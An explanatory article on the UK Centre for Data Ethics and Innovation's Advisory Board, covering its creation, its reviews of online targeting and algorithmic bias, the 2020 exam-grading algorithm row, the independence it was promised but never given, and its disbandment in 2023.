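# The Advisory Board of the UK Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and its closure in 2023

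## What was the Advisory Board, and how independent was it meant to be?

The Advisory Board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) was a group of outside experts appointed by UK ministers to guide the Centre, a government unit that advised on data and artificial intelligence (AI). Civil servants did the unit's daily work, and board members gave it a few days a month. The board served from November 2018 until 9 September 2023, when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) closed it. DSIT had taken over the Centre earlier that year.

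The department did not announce the closure publicly. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported it later that month in *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*. Officials had marked the board's web page as closed in a way that sent no email alert to subscribers. Computer Weekly's *UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board* (2023) followed with more from a former member. The end of eight part-time posts was newsworthy because Rishi Sunak's government was preparing to host a global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November and was presenting Britain as a leader in governing AI. The closure also went against a promise ministers had made in 2018 that the Centre would become independent under its own law. A former senior official told The Record that people at the Centre had assumed "that was where we were headed".

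### From the 2017 Budget to the first board

Several groups had asked for such a body before the government created one. In June 2017 the Royal Society and the British Academy, the national academies for science and for the humanities and social sciences, called for an institution to oversee the rules on data use as a whole. Labour peers tried to write one into the Data Protection Bill. Lord Stevenson, who spoke for Labour in the Lords, later said they had in mind the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, the independent regulator of fertility treatment and embryo research, but could not fit their amendments within the scope of the bill.

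The Chancellor announced the Centre in the Autumn Budget of November 2017, which gave it £9 million over three years. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge reproduced the announcement's description of it as a "world-first advisory body". Ottoline Leyser, who had co-chaired the academies' report, welcomed the news in a letter to a Lords committee. She understood that the Centre would begin on an interim basis, and hoped that Parliament would have a robust role in scrutinising it (Leyser, 2017).

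On 13 June 2018 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), the Centre's first parent department, named Roger Taylor as chair and opened a public consultation. Taylor had co-founded Dr Foster, a healthcare data analysis company, and set up the Open Public Services Network at the Royal Society of Arts, according to the UK government's *Huge boost to UK's data capability*. The UK government's *Roger Taylor*, an official biography, dates the appointment from July 2018 and describes a career across media, industry and regulation. He was also chairing Ofqual, England's exams regulator. The Royal Society (2018) said it was "very pleased" to see the Centre take shape.

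The consultation ran for twelve weeks and drew over 100 responses. Respondents included companies such as Google, Microsoft and BAE Systems, and civil society groups such as the consumer association Which? and the privacy group medConfidential.

No church appears on the published list of respondents, although a bishop was about to join the board. Ministers replied on 20 November 2018, in the UK government's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), and gave the Centre three functions. It was to look for gaps in the rules on data and AI, set out best practice for people who use data and AI, and advise government where law or policy needed to change.

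The UK government announced the board the same day. *Stellar new board appointed to lead world-first Centre for Data Ethics* lists eleven members besides Taylor. The department had chosen them through open competition that summer for two-year terms from 26 November.

- From the data and software business came Edwina Dunn, a founder of the customer-data company Dunnhumby, Kriti Sharma of the software firm Sage, and Richard Sargeant of ASI Data Science.
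- Dame Patricia Hodgson, a former chair of the communications regulator Ofcom, and Dame Glenys Stacey, the Chief Inspector of Probation, knew regulation from the inside. Stacey joined in February 2019.
- The academics were the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, the machine-learning researcher Adrian Weller, the fertility scientist Lord Winston, and Susan Liautaud, who taught at Stanford's public policy school.
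- Baroness Rock and Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, had both served on the House of Lords committee on AI.

The surviving statement of members' pay, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Remuneration information of the CDEI advisory board* (2021), dates from October 2021 and so describes a later board. It lists pay of £10,800 a year for up to three days a month, or £300 a day for a member who worked the full allowance. Ministers in 2018 had expected a similar commitment of two to three days a month. Taylor's role required much more time, at two or three days a week.

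### How the independence was supposed to work

The Centre was legally part of its department, DCMS. The November response made it "an advisory committee of DCMS", staffed by the department's civil servants, and the Centre's *Centre for Data Ethics (CDEI) 2 Year Strategy* (2019) described it as "not a separate legal entity". Its funding came through DCMS and its chair answered to the Secretary of State for its performance, so any independence it had came from its working arrangements.

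The chair had to agree the annual work programme with the Secretary of State. Taylor explained the procedure to MPs in February 2019 (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Work of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2019). The board would sign off a letter proposing the year's work, the minister would discuss it, and the board would have to accept the final version, so each side could in effect block a topic. The minister could also ask for an extra topic at any time, and the Centre would consider whether it could do anything useful with the request.

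The government set some of the Centre's first-year work before the members' terms began, commissioning two reviews in the Autumn Budget of 2018. One was to study algorithmic bias, unfair differences in how automated or computer-assisted decisions treat people. The other was to study online targeting, the use of data about people to decide what they see online. Taylor told the committee that the choice came out of talks between the Centre, the Treasury and the department. The chair, in post since July, could take part in those talks, but the other eleven members are unlikely to have had much say.

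The minister's control was supposed to end once the two sides had agreed a topic. Hansard's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018) records Lord Ashton of Hyde, the DCMS minister in the Lords, saying in a debate on 21 November 2018 that the Secretary of State would agree the work plan, but "what the centre says will not be up to him". The Centre would publish its reports, and the government would reply to substantive recommendations within six months, an improvement on the yearly response offered in the June consultation. Ashton said that the deadline would bind every department. Departments could still reject the recommendations.

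The Centre was not a regulator and could not make anyone cooperate. Ashton believed it had no specific power to demand information, and promised to check. Darren Jones, a Labour MP, asked Taylor what powers the Centre would have if the Department for Work and Pensions refused to let it look at something. "None", Taylor replied, apart from the power to say publicly that the department had refused. For the targeting review, Taylor planned to work with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, which could demand information by law.

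The Centre's formal terms of reference, which the government annexed to its response, omit most of these safeguards. The annex sets out the three functions and an expectation that the advice be "independent, impartial, proportionate and evidence-based". The agreed work programme and the six-month reply appear only in the main text of the response, as government policy. The annex's only provision on powers is a request that the Centre assess which ones it might need later. It also requires the Centre to weigh the economic effects of its advice, including Britain's appeal to investors in data-driven technology.

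The UK government's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* (2018) contained draft terms under which the Centre would report regularly to Parliament on whether the rules for data and AI were adequate, and might set high-level ethical principles for their use. The final terms dropped both tasks and added an annual report instead. Although the Centre was meant to be independent, it would send this report to the Secretary of State, the minister it advised, who would lay it before Parliament.

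### The promise of a statutory footing

A body has a statutory footing when an Act of Parliament establishes it and sets its powers, so that a minister alone cannot remove them. In the June consultation, the government itself called a statutory footing "critical in building the Centre's long-term capacity, independence and authority", and raised the possibility of a legal power to request information from businesses, regulators and departments. It wanted to start without an Act because legislation takes time and the problems were already pressing. It also expected an interim period to show which functions the Centre needed before an Act fixed them, and repeated this point in its November response. Most respondents who favoured a statutory body agreed that the Centre should start work first and gain its statutory footing later.

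Ministers repeated the promise throughout 2018 but never gave a date. In April Ashton told peers that the Centre would have "a statutory basis in due course", according to Hansard (2018). The wording in the consultation was "as soon as possible", and in the November response it was "at the earliest appropriate opportunity", subject to approvals and to space in the legislative timetable.

The strongest commitment to independence came from Margot James, the digital minister, in the Commons on 20 November. Liam Byrne, for Labour, had complained that the new body's independence had no statutory basis. James answered that legislation would follow as soon as parliamentary time allowed. She added, according to Hansard's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), that ministers wanted the Centre to be "totally independent of the Government in due course", which implied that it was not yet so.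 James believed the Centre could not become a world-leading authority without such independence.

Taylor, however, told the Science and Technology Committee that a statutory footing would not make "the blindest bit of difference", because the board would act independently anyway. In Taylor's view, until there was an Act, the board's independence depended on how its members behaved and on their refusing work they thought a poor use of public money. Taylor still called securing an advisory body's independence in law "absolutely the right thing to do", and hoped the government would take this up early in 2020.

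Taylor had a point about the advice, since a board of established people with other careers can write a critical report without an Act of Parliament behind it. But the members' good conduct could not protect the board itself, which ministers had created by administrative decision and could end the same way. In September 2021 the government said that it was not planning a statutory footing "at this time" (Parallel Parliament, 2021).

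### Doubts in 2018

According to Hansard, Lord Stevenson told the Lords the day after the launch that the whole benefit of the Centre was that it would be independent, long-term and able to look at big issues "without fear or favour", but that the department housing it would probably also judge its success. He asked how independent such a committee could be in practice and how much of the fertility regulator's model remained. Ashton replied that the comparison with the regulator was imperfect. He said that much of the thinking about embryology had come before the science was in use, whereas AI was already in operation, and the government wanted to get started.

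Many people also wondered what role was left for the Centre. Byrne counted twelve regulators and advisory bodies with some oversight of the internet and called the Centre the thirteenth. The government was setting up an AI Council and an Office for AI at the same time, and the Alan Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute were working on similar questions outside government. In *The Information Commissioner's response* (2018), Elizabeth Denham, who led the ICO, welcomed the assurance that the Centre would not regulate and urged it not to duplicate existing roles. She was also wary of giving the Centre new powers, because a power to request information might conflict with the ICO's own and affect the ICO's investigations.

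James's answers in the Commons did little to settle the question. MPs raised online hate speech, market concentration, political campaigning and the effects of technology on children, and each time the minister pointed to another body or to a forthcoming White Paper. When Chi Onwurah described a recruitment service that favoured men for better-paid jobs, and said that such cases needed enforcement rather than ethical investigation, James again referred to future legislation.

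Some businesses told the consultation that the plans for the Centre focused too much on ethics and too little on innovation. Charities, campaign groups and academics feared instead that a Centre with close links to industry might fail to challenge unethical practice. The government replied that the two aims supported each other, because clear ethical rules would give companies the confidence to innovate, but it accepted that the Centre should watch for conflicts of interest. Ashton called the double purpose "a good tension for the centre to consider". Baroness O'Neill, a philosopher, was less comfortable with it and warned the Lords how readily innovation drives ethics.

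The membership partly supports that worry but does not prove it. Dunn, Sharma and Sargeant all held senior posts in companies that worked with data or software, and Taylor had built a data business. They served alongside former regulators, academics and a bishop, and a board with no experience of the industry would have struggled to advise on it. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2019) began publishing agendas and minutes in January 2019, so outsiders could follow the board's discussions fairly early. A single register of members' outside interests, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *CDEI Advisory Board* (2020), first appeared on 1 May 2020, about seventeen months into the first members' two-year terms.

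## What did the Centre advise under Roger Taylor, and what came of it?

Under Roger Taylor, the Centre completed the two reviews the government had commissioned in 2018, on online targeting and algorithmic bias. The Centre's civil servants researched and drafted the reviews, while board members sat on a steering group for each. According to CDEI's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Minutes* for January 2019, Edwina Dunn, Patricia Hodgson, Glenys Stacey and Adrian Weller were in the targeting group. Richard Sargeant and Kriti Sharma were in the bias group, with Weller as a secondary member. Each group planned to meet about every six weeks, and the full board commented on both reviews as they developed.

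### The review of online targeting

The first review, CDEI's *Online targeting* (2020), appeared on 4 February. It concentrates on personalised advertising and on recommendation systems, which choose what goes into a social media feed or which video to suggest next. Both record how people behave online, predict what each person is most likely to respond to, show it to them, and use the response to improve the next prediction. The Centre accepted that the internet would be hard to use without some such filtering, but objected that a handful of companies had great power to influence people through these systems and that outsiders could not get the data to check the effects.

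The staff drew on a literature review led by David Beer of York University, a public call for evidence, interviews with platforms, and a study of eight regulators' powers. They and the polling company Ipsos MORI also ran a public dialogue, which included sessions with young people, people in financial difficulty and people with mental health problems, according to CDEI's minutes for September 2019. Participants talked to experts and tried to change their settings on the major platforms, but some could not. Even those who considered themselves knowledgeable about data were shocked at how widespread and sophisticated targeting was.

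In the accompanying survey, people judged targeting largely by its purpose. While 82% thought it acceptable for the NHS to target people who should have a flu jab, only 19% said the same of a gambling company targeting the people most likely to bet. Only 36% believed they had meaningful control over how companies targeted them, and Computer Weekly reported that 29% trusted platforms to target them responsibly. More people supported an independent regulator (61%) than self-regulation (17%).

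These figures are a good reason to regulate, but they don't settle what a regulator should do. The dialogue participants at first wanted to ban extreme or unreliable content, then became less keen as they discussed who would decide what counted as extreme or unreliable. Most came to prefer that platforms make it less prominent.

The Centre wanted the government's planned online harms regulator to cover targeting as well, with a code of practice requiring platforms to assess and explain the effects of their systems. It did not propose banning any form of targeting. It called its approach "systemic" because the same item can be harmless or harmful depending on how a system spreads it. A conspiracy video poses little risk if ten people see it, but much more if a platform spreads it to millions, especially to those its systems predict are most likely to engage with it.

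The regulator would need powers to demand information and to give independent experts access to a platform's data for audits. The Centre also wanted it to be able to make platforms give academic researchers secure access, since questions such as whether recommendations contribute to radicalisation or poor mental health could not otherwise be answered well. Platforms would have to publish archives of political adverts, of adverts for jobs, credit and housing, and of adverts for age-restricted products. A political campaign could then see and contest claims that its opponents had shown only to selected voters.

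The board's influence is easiest to see in that last proposal. In January 2019 members repeated that they wanted to keep political campaigning in the review. In April, according to CDEI's minutes, they asked for elections and democracy to feature more clearly, and gave the example of opposing campaigns that cannot see what the other side is telling voters. The minutes do not prove that the archive was the board's idea, but the final report closely addresses the board's concern. The minutes also show that in June members pressed the staff on how far data protection law could be relied on, and the report concluded that existing law and self-regulation were not enough. By January 2020, according to the minutes, the board was mostly concerned with making the recommendations clear to the press and public.

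### What became of the targeting advice

Ministers had promised to reply to recommendations within six months, which gave them until August 2020 for those on targeting and May 2021 for those on bias. The board had thought this too slow and asked for three months. It is unclear whether ministers met either deadline, and the laws that followed are a better guide to what they accepted.

The Online Safety Act 2023 put much of the advice on regulation into law. It made Ofcom, the communications regulator, responsible for online safety, and it requires platforms to consider how their algorithms affect the risk that users will encounter illegal content and that children will encounter harmful content. Ofcom can demand information and have an outside expert report on a service. Ministers had planned for a regulator before the review came out, so the Centre cannot take much credit for that part. The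 Act is narrower than the Centre wanted. In 2022 ministers dropped the proposed duties on content that is legal but harmful to adults, which left out much of what had worried the dialogue participants, such as political polarisation.

Researchers had to wait longer, because the 2023 Act only required Ofcom to report on their access to platforms' data. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then allowed ministers to make regulations requiring platforms to provide information for independent research into online safety. This is close to what the Centre had recommended five years earlier, although the Act does not oblige ministers to make the regulations.

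The advertising archives fared worst, because the Online Safety Act contains no general duty to publish them. The Elections Act 2022 requires online political material to carry the name of whoever is behind it. This helps a voter who sees an advert, but not a journalist or rival looking for the adverts a campaign has shown to other people.

### The exam grades of August 2020

The bias review was due to follow in spring 2020. According to CDEI's minutes, the board agreed in March to postpone it because of the pandemic, but wanted it ready to publish at any point. Before the review came out, an algorithm from Ofqual, the regulator that Taylor also chaired, caused a national row.

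England's schools had closed that March and the government had cancelled the summer exams. In evidence to MPs on 2 September, published as the House of Commons Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children’s services* (2020), Taylor said Ofqual had advised ministers to hold exams with social distancing or, failing that, to delay them. Calculated grades were its third choice. He said the Education Secretary, Gavin Williamson, chose calculated grades without consulting Ofqual further, and told it to keep results in line with earlier years. Taylor accepted that Ofqual was then responsible for the algorithm's design.

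Teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would have achieved and ranked the students in each subject. For most classes, the model used the ranking and the school's past results, not the teachers' grades. Suppose a school had 20 history students, and in recent years 10% of its history students had received an A, 30% a B, 40% a C and 20% a D. The model would start with two As, six Bs, eight Cs and four Ds, and adjust these numbers if the new class had done better or worse in earlier exams than previous classes. It then assigned the grades in rank order. If the teachers had proposed five As and the model made no adjustment, the students ranked third, fourth and fifth would each get a B, however good their work.

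When students received their A-level results on 13 August, about 39% of grades were lower than teachers had proposed. Taylor told MPs to imagine 1,000 students who each had an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year about 200 of them would miss that grade in the exam, so the model gave about 200 of them a B. This could produce a sensible national total, but nobody could know which 200 would have missed the A, and all 1,000 could reasonably consider themselves A-grade students. Taylor said the fundamental mistake was to believe that the scheme "would ever be acceptable to the public".

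MPs were more concerned with which students had lost out. Robert Halfon, who chaired the committee, cited government figures for grades C and above. The model's results were 10.42 percentage points below the teachers' for poorer students and 8.34 points below for richer ones. Michelle Meadows, Ofqual's research director, replied that the gap in final grades between these groups had barely changed from previous years. Both could be right, because Halfon was comparing the results with the teachers' grades and Meadows with past exams. Ofqual's comparison was a fair test of whether the model had widened existing gaps, but it showed little about how the model had treated strong students at schools with weak results.

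Ofqual knew about such students. One MP said it had estimated that they made up 0.2% of candidates. Taylor said that legal advice had ruled out adding special rules for them in advance, so Ofqual was relying on appeals. Ofqual also knew that the model could not be applied properly to small classes, so teachers' grades counted for more there. That helped private schools, which tend to have smaller classes, though Taylor said that standardising grades had still reduced their advantage overall.

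Against Ofqual's advice, Williamson had announced that students could appeal using mock exam results. Ofqual published rules for these appeals on the afternoon of Saturday 15 August. Taylor said Williamson's office had agreed to them, but Williamson telephoned that evening to object. The board met late that night (Ofqual, 2020), and Ofqual removed the rules from its website. Ofqual's *Emergency Board Meeting* (2020) records another session at 9.30 p.m. on Sunday, the evening when, by Taylor's account, Ofqual decided to drop the model. On Monday the government announced that students would receive their teachers' grades.

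After the change, universities had to sort out places they had already allocated. According to the Office for Students' *Draft minutes of the extraordinary board meeting held on 21 August 2020* (2020), some 15,000 students now met the terms of their first-choice offers, and between 10,000 and 12,000 of them were looking to move. One MP told Taylor that the reversal had brought in more complaints than the original A-level results.

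According to Ofqual's minutes of 3 September, Taylor still believed that no other algorithm would have led to a different outcome. This is persuasive for the national figures, because teachers had proposed far more high grades than usual and any model that kept results near earlier levels had to lower many of them. But a different model could have lowered different people's grades, and Ofqual had tested 11 or 12 before choosing one.

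The episode also complicates the case for a statutory footing. Ofqual had one, along with a legal duty to issue valid grades that commanded public confidence, and it still withdrew its guidance after a minister's phone call. Taylor insisted that Ofqual had acted "with full independence", and said it had to avoid contradicting the minister's stated policy in order to manage public confidence. But Ofqual's legal duties gave it grounds to resist the mock exam policy and, a day later, to abandon the model.

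### Taylor's two posts

Nothing in the minutes or in Taylor's evidence suggests that the Centre helped to design the grading model. Taylor told MPs that a programme board of Ofqual, the Department for Education and the exam boards had overseen the work. Ofqual also had ten outside advisers, who Meadows said came from bodies such as the University of Oxford and Ofsted, the schools inspectorate. Neither Taylor nor Meadows named the Centre. The Centre's minutes for April and May 2020 do not mention the model and record no declared interests.

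The lack of contact protects the Centre from blame, but it also looks like a missed opportunity. On 30 April, while Ofqual was working on its model, Faculty, an AI company the Centre had hired through a competitive tender, gave the Centre's board a presentation on how to detect and reduce bias in decision-making algorithms. Sargeant, who was at the meeting, had come from Faculty when it was called ASI Data Science, but the minutes do not show whether he had any part in choosing the company. Taylor was the obvious link between the Centre and Ofqual. In his defence, Ofqual had its own statisticians and sole legal responsibility for the grades, and the Centre had moved much of its small staff to work on the pandemic.

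There is little sign of a formal barrier between the two posts. Stacey, who sat on the Centre's board, became Ofqual's acting chief regulator in late August, so two of the Centre's twelve board members were running the exams regulator. Both attended the Centre's meeting on 24 September, where the minutes record "a number of new interests declared" without naming them. Taylor introduced the discussion of the bias review, and the minutes do not record either of them leaving the meeting. The board did decide to write the review's preface collectively, whereas Taylor alone had signed the foreword to the targeting report. The minutes give no reason, but a preface on the dangers of algorithms signed by Ofqual's chair would have attracted ridicule.

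Taylor stepped down from Ofqual at the end of 2020 but stayed at the Centre for some months. CDEI's January minutes show that board members' terms, originally due to end in November 2020, had been extended to May 2021. CDEI's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Agenda* still listed Taylor for the 20 May meeting. Hansard records that by 10 September Dunn had become interim chair while ministers looked for a permanent one. The timing suggests that Taylor's term ran out, not that he was dismissed over the exams.

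### The review of algorithmic bias

CDEI finally published its second review, *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making*, on 27 November 2020. It covers recruitment, policing, financial services and local government. CDEI's minutes of the board's first meeting show that streaming services and online dating had also been possible subjects. The staff chose areas where decisions could do more to change a person's life.

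Bias can enter such a decision at several points. When a tool sorts job applications, for example, the bias may come from the data. If a company has mostly hired men, a model trained on its past choices will give higher scores to applicants who resemble them. Removing each applicant's sex from the data may not help, because the designers may have kept other details, such as career breaks, that tend to differ between men and women. The employer can also introduce bias when using the tool. A recruiter may reject everyone with a low score without looking further, or give a disabled applicant an online test without the adjustments that the law requires.

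Human recruiters are biased too, and the Centre found no clear evidence on whether algorithms were better or worse than the people they replaced. It did not conclude that people should make all these decisions unaided, but advised organisations to examine the whole process and measure its results for different groups. Many lacked the data to do this, partly because they wrongly believed that data protection law stopped them from collecting it.

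Most of the 17 recommendations were for existing bodies to clarify or enforce existing law. The Centre saw no need yet for a new regulator or an Act of Parliament on algorithmic bias. A recent judgment gave this view some support. The Court of Appeal had ruled that South Wales Police broke its equality duty by failing to take reasonable steps to check its facial recognition software for bias, even though there was no evidence that the software was biased.

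The Centre's strongest recommendation was a mandatory duty of transparency for every public body whose algorithms have a significant influence on significant decisions about individuals, who often cannot choose another provider. Each body would have to publish how it decided to use the algorithm, what type it was, how it fitted into the overall decision, and what it had done to ensure fair treatment. The board had raised transparency and the standards expected of the public sector in January 2020. A year earlier, it had suggested looking at how public bodies buy technology, and the final recommendation covered ethical standards in government contracts.

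One of the review's three independent advisers responded to it in *Reviewing bias is welcome* (2020), written for the Institute for the Future of Work, a research organisation. The adviser welcomed many of the conclusions but said the report "does not go far enough". The adviser argued that the government had asked about "bias", a word people associate mainly with individual prejudice, when the larger danger was that algorithms would amplify historic inequalities. The board had some sympathy with this view, and in September had asked the staff to make clear that an unbiased system is not necessarily a fair or ethical one.

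The exams affected public opinion less than the row over them suggested. In the Centre's polling before August, 57% of people knew that organisations used algorithms to help make decisions about them, and 19% of that group objected in principle to the use of an algorithm even if it was "fair and accurate". By October, 62% knew, and 23% of that group objected.

### From a transparency duty to the ATRS

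The transparency recommendation led to the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template for public bodies to describe an algorithmic tool, why they use it and what part people play in the decision. The Cabinet Office's digital and data team developed it with the Centre and published the first version in November 2021. The Centre had suggested a pilot before any obligation, and participation was voluntary at first. Few public bodies took part, and by 2023 the Centre's board was worried about the resources for this work.

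In February 2024 ministers said that government departments would have to use the standard, and that they intended to extend it to the rest of the public sector over time. The requirement was government policy rather than legislation. It also covered some arm's-length bodies that deal directly with the public, but not councils or police forces, although local government and policing were two of the four sectors in which the Centre had found a need for more openness. In January 2025, more than four years after the review, the Commons Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 published records.

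## Why was the board never made independent, and why was it closed?

On 10 September 2021 John Whittingdale, the minister for media and data, told Parliament that the Centre would not get the legal independence ministers had promised in 2018, at least for the time being. According to Hansard, he called the Centre's status as an expert committee "adequate" in his written statement and ended the plan for it to report to Parliament separately from DCMS. MPs could still question ministers about the Centre, as they could about any other team in the department.

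Whittingdale's reason was that the Centre's job had changed from mainly advising on what policy should be. Its primary role would now be "operationalising government's data and AI policy", which meant helping companies and public bodies put existing policy into practice. The argument is coherent, because an adviser who may have to criticise a policy needs much more protection from the people who make it than a team that carries it out. But ministers had chosen the new job themselves. In 2018 they had expected a trial period to show which legal powers the Centre needed, and three years later they gave it work that required no such powers.

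### How the plan for an Act faded

The first board had pressed for legislation. According to CDEI's minutes of the July 2019 meeting, members wanted the Centre included in an early bill because the problems it dealt with were urgent. Erika Lewis, a DCMS official, told them that the department would first need a detailed proposal on the Centre's remit and powers. The September minutes show that the board discussed what kind of arm's-length body the Centre might become and how to fund it outside central government.

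No bill followed, and the board's demands became milder. In September 2020 members agreed to keep pursuing independence "in the medium term", according to CDEI. By January 2021 some members, though apparently not the whole board, were arguing for a statutory body that might answer to Parliament. CDEI's minutes do not name them. Closeness to government was also useful. According to CDEI's minutes for May 2021, demand for the Centre's expertise was growing, and members stressed the importance of strong relationships across Whitehall.

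Meanwhile, DCMS was rethinking the Centre's purpose. Its National Data Strategy of September 2020 proposed that the Centre monitor AI, work with partner organisations and test possible interventions. The department also asked the public whether statutory status would help. In November, according to the Centre, the board told officials that the strategy had largely left out the concept of ethics and advised them to give ethics a clearer role. DCMS and the Centre then hired consultants to advise on the Centre's mission and structure.

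Outside pressure had little effect. In 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the Prime Minister on ethical standards, recommended that the Centre look for gaps in AI regulation and advise regulators on them. It wanted the government to clarify the Centre's purpose quickly and then make the Centre independent by law. DCMS's *Government Response to the Committee on Standards in Public Life’s 2020 Report* (2021), published in May, left open whether to make the Centre independent, and Whittingdale's statement settled the question four months later. In February 2024 the government told the committee, in DSIT's *Department for Science, Innovation & Technology input to the Committee on Standards* (2024), that other central teams did the job the committee had wanted the Centre to do.

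### From advice to AI assurance

AI assurance, which became one of the Centre's three main programmes, is an example of the new role. It covers the tests, audits and certificates that give others grounds to trust an AI system. An employer buying software to sort job applications can rarely find out alone whether the software marks women down. An outside auditor could test it and certify the result, but only if there are agreed standards to test against and enough auditors with the right skills. The Centre set out to help create both. In October 2021, according to CDEI, its staff were running pilot projects and preparing a "roadmap" for building a market for assurance.

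The Centre did not become an auditor itself. It worked with the Recruitment and Employment Confederation, an industry body, on guidance for using AI in hiring, and with the government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles on self-driving cars (Dunn, 2023, *Edwina Dunn*). In June 2023, according to CDEI, it launched a collection of assurance techniques with 14 case studies.

Much of the assurance programme followed from the bias review, which had recommended that organisations measure how their systems treated different groups. But the review had also recommended that ministers impose a legal duty on public bodies. The assurance programme mostly produced help that organisations were free to ignore, and it gave the Centre fewer occasions to recommend changes to the law to ministers.

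Board members still questioned the staff's plans. According to CDEI's minutes, in October 2022 they suggested that regulation would persuade some organisations to use assurance and competition would persuade others, and recommended learning from the nuclear and cybersecurity industries. In March 2023, according to CDEI, they challenged the staff's focus on regulatory compliance as the reason organisations would want assurance. They thought the need for redress, a remedy for people harmed by a system, might matter too.

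The new board had less formal authority than the first. Under the terms of reference in CDEI's *Advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021), members were to support individual projects and help set priorities, but they had no responsibility for the "final sign-off" of publications. The first board had signed off the interim reports of both reviews in 2019. Any dispute that the new members and the Centre's managers could not settle would go to a senior DCMS official and, if necessary, to the Secretary of State.

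### The board of 2021 and its interim chairs

Twelve members attended the new board's first meeting in October 2021. Four had served since the first board: Edwina Dunn, Baroness Rock, Richard Sargeant and Adrian Weller. CDEI's *Advisory Board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2022) includes biographies of the newcomers. Among them were Rumman Chowdhury, who led the machine-learning ethics team at Twitter, Jack Clark, who had co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and Marion Oswald, a legal academic at Northumbria who chaired a data ethics committee for West Midlands Police.

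techUK, the technology industry's trade association, was delighted that Chowdhury, Martin Hosken of VMware and Jessica Lennard of Visa all came from its member companies. The other newcomers were Eddie Copeland, who worked with London's boroughs on technology, James Plunkett of the charity Citizens Advice, and Mimi Zou, a specialist in law and technology. The philosopher and the bishop had gone. On the day of the announcement, CDEI's *Continuing to improve equity diversity inclusion* (2021) conceded that the board needed to become more diverse.

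Ministers never appointed a permanent chair to succeed Roger Taylor. Recruitment had begun by May 2021, when staff told the board that applications for the board and its chair were strong. The search was continuing in October, and a year later Dunn was still interim chair. When she left in January 2023, she wrote that Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning who had worked at Amazon, would chair the board "on an interim basis until September 2023". He held the post until the board closed. A permanent chair would have been appointed for three years, so anyone who took the job in late 2021 would still have been in office then.

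The board was also shrinking. It had thirteen members in October 2022, including Lawrence, who had not been at the first meeting. By March 2023 the four who had served on the first board no longer appeared in the minutes, and by June Lennard had gone too. No new names appeared, leaving eight members.

### What happened between June and October 2023

The board met on 20 June 2023 and heard from the Office for AI about the government's plans for regulation. The minutes contain no mention of closure or of extending members' terms, although the terms of reference were due for review that month. A former member told The Record anonymously that they had assumed the board would continue. Members learned around August that it would not. The same person told Computer Weekly that DSIT wanted a more flexible way of consulting outside experts and would choose them from a pool.

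Lawrence opened the meeting on 5 September by saying it would be the board's last, according to CDEI's minutes. Six other members attended. Clark sent apologies, as he had for both earlier meetings that year. The staff presented their projects as usual and asked for advice on a competition to reduce bias in AI systems. Whittingdale, who had left government after the 2021 statement and since returned, joined to thank the members and said the department would be keen to draw on their expertise after their terms ended.

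The board closed four days later, on 9 September. The only public sign was the note on its web page. The lack of an email alert is by itself weak evidence that officials wanted to hide the closure, because the Centre had already changed the biographies at least once without changing their update date. They are dated April 2022 but call Lawrence interim chair, a post he took up in early 2023. However, DSIT made no announcement elsewhere either.

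The Centre first commented publicly on 26 September, in the blog post *Championing responsible innovation* (2023). It said that the board's "terms have now ended", thanked the members and published warm farewells from four of them. The Record and Computer Weekly reported the closure around the same time, and The Next Web's *UK quietly dismisses independent AI advisory board, alarming tech sector* (2023) followed on 28 September. The minutes of the final meeting were online by 12 October. On 17 October Viscount Camrose, answering for DSIT, told the Lords that the members had served fixed terms ending in September (Hansard).

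### Sacked, or at the end of their terms?

"Sacked" is misleading if it means ministers dismissed members before their appointments ended. The terms of reference gave members two years, and ministers had announced the board almost exactly two years before it closed. Dunn's article had also made the September date public eight months earlier, at least for the interim chair.

The government's account gets the dates right but omits that DSIT chose to abolish the board. The end of eight appointments did not require this. Members' terms could run for a third year, and ministers had extended the first board's terms before recruiting a second. The anonymous member told Computer Weekly that there was "certainly an option for the board to continue", and the rules support this. Oswald, writing under her own name on the Centre's blog, called the event "the disbanding of the Advisory Board", which is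 fairer than either "sacked" or "terms have now ended".

Lawrence told The Record that he had had "strong suspicions" about the closure but that "there was no conversation with me" beforehand. Computer Weekly took him to mean that nobody had spoken to him before the decision. This seems right, since he had chaired the last meeting and the closure cannot have surprised him on 9 September. The omission was strange because the terms of reference made the chair the link between the board and the department.

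DSIT may have decided to close the board well before August. In January 2021, with the first board's terms due to end in May, DCMS was already designing the recruitment of the next one. The minutes for 2023 show no such preparation, but DSIT may have planned to extend the existing terms instead, so the minutes don't establish when it decided on closure.

Saving money is an unlikely motive. At the pay rate published in 2021, eight members cost £86,400 a year.

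### The criticism and the government's replies

Most of the insider criticism came from two anonymous people, a former board member and a former senior official at the Centre. The board member spoke to both The Record and Computer Weekly, and The Next Web repeated their reports, so the three articles are not three independent accounts. The named critics, Lawrence and Oswald, were more restrained. Hosken and Zou did not criticise the closure when they wrote for the Centre's blog, but a government blog was an unlikely place for such criticism.

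The anonymous member was mainly worried about openness. Board members had gone through the standard public appointments process, and the board published minutes. The member thought that this, along with the members' varied backgrounds, "helped give the CDEI its independence". DSIT's spokesperson replied that the new approach would bring in "a diverse range of opinion and insight", including from former members, but did not say whether the department would publish the advisers' names, interests or advice.

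It was unclear who the advisers would be. The member had understood that they would come from outside government, but both the spokesperson and Camrose referred to expertise "from across" the department. Under the old arrangement, the minutes were short and rarely identified speakers, but outsiders could at least see what the board had questioned.

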